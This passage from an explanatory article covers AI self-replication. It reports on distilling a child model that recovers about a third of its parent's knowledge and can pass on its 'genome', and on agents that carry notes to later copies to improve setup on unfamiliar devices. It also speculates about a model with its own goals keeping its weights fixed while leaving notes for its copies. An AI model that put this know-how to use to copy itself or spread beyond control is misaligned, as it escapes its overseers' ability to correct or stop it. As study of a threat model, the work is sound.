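$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{child's score} - \text{chance}}{\text{parent's score} - \text{chance}}$$

For example, if guessing would give 25%, the parent scores 55% and the child scores 35%, the recovery is one third. The child's actual recovery was roughly one third after training on 2 billion tokens. This training took about two days on an H200, a data-centre graphics card that costs $100–200 to rent for that long, or three days on a top-end gaming card. Copying the parent's 1.2 GB weight file would take seconds.

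A third is a decent result for so little training, since Qwen3-0.6B-Base originally learned from about 36 trillion tokens. More teaching might not help much. One of the best-fitting curves levels off at about 41% recovery, although a straight line fits the data equally well. Hintze estimates that a child taught with 10 billion tokens would have about two thirds of its parent's knowledge. That is well above 41%, so it presumably refers to a different measure, such as the 100 factual questions in the study.

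Teaching passed on the genome much better than it passed on the parent's knowledge. After about a billion tokens of teaching, most of the genomes the child wrote out worked, and many were exact. A genome from a child with 800 million tokens of teaching was used to train a grandchild. A taught copy can therefore reproduce even when it is far less capable than its parent.

Most of the heritable changes are losses, and these also follow a pattern. The child was best at predicting the sort of text its parent generates unprompted, and it kept more of the facts on which the parent's confidence was highest. It lost rare knowledge first. Hintze measured only one generation but expects each further one to lose more, as happens when researchers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models.

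Selection might in principle counteract the decay, but it would need many children to choose from. Producing 100 children at 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one gaming card. Larger models would need far more computation, and the smallest model that wrote a working genome in Hintze's tests is 45 times the size of this one.

### Changes outside the weights

Later copies can do better than earlier ones even if their weights never change, because an agent also has instructions, a harness and notes. These take up very little space, and an agent can edit them in seconds. A model can also usually follow a note despite errors, such as a misspelled word, that would stop a program.

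Good notes are still hard to write. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what it will face next. Anthropic uses a process it calls "dreaming" to help Claude organise and correct its memory.

Notes from earlier agents reportedly made a large difference in Zhou and Freeman's October 2026 study of cheap devices. 华尔街见闻 describes a test in which Qwen3.5-9B had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. If an agent failed or got stuck, the system started a new one and gave it the previous agent's notes, error messages and record of what it had tried. The success rate was 45% in the first generation and between 61% and 84% in the second through sixth, although the weights did not change.

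These success rates cover only the stage of setting up the software, and the agents weren't installing copies of themselves. If the rates applied to a whole replication, the average number of machines in a chain where each copy makes one attempt would rise from 1.8 to about 6.

The word "generation" is also a little misleading here, because the system started each new agent, rather than a parent agent creating it on another machine. Part of the improvement may come from trying again with a record of what went wrong. Such a record would still help a replicator that kept meeting the same kind of device, but the result is weaker evidence that notes would help with a device no earlier copy had seen.

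According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Anthropic has not found any replicator that is fully out of control, but it thinks agents are getting better at passing useful adaptations on to later copies.

Other evidence suggests that agents often save the wrong things. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post apparently written by an AI agent, summarises a study that gave agents a series of puzzles and later gave them the same kinds of puzzle again. The notes the agents chose to keep saved almost none of the effort of solving a puzzle the second time. When agents got back notes about the specific task, they solved 52% of the puzzles, compared with 81% when they got no such notes.

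That comparison doesn't prove the notes did harm, since agents may have written more about the hardest puzzles. When the researchers told the agents exactly what to keep, the savings were much larger. The system in Anthropic's test likewise handed over the notes automatically, so its result may reflect a well-designed harness more than what a small model would do by itself.

### Whether acquired change counts as evolution

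Hintze suggests that a model that copied its weights and fine-tuned the copy would be doing "Lamarckian self-modification", not Darwinian evolution. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck was a French naturalist who thought that animals pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. 华尔街见闻 also compares notes to Lamarckian inheritance.

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't require inherited differences to arise at random. If several lines of replicas were spreading and those with better notes made more copies, natural selection would be acting on the notes. That didn't happen in the test that 华尔街见闻 describes, because no line of agents out-reproduced another. The agents improved by reading notes left by earlier agents.

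If replicas get better at spreading, the concern is much the same whether or not the improvement counts as evolution. Exact copying rules out random variation, but it also preserves acquired improvements. Once an agent has written a useful note, or someone has fine-tuned a better model, every later copy can include that improvement without any loss.

Deliberate change can also be much faster than random mutation. Hintze's population of text genomes nearly died out before it became good at copying itself. By contrast, a useful note can help the next copy, and a bad one is less likely to be fatal.

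Notes can't make up for every weakness. They have to fit in the context window, and the model has to understand and apply them. They help most with problems the model can already solve some of the time. Larger gains would probably require changing the weights, which takes more resources and is easier to get wrong.

A model with goals of its own might also have a reason to avoid such changes. Hintze's paper ends with a message asking any AI that reads it not to make itself evolve, partly because its distant descendants would no longer be the same model. A model that cared about this could keep its weights unchanged and still leave notes for its copies.
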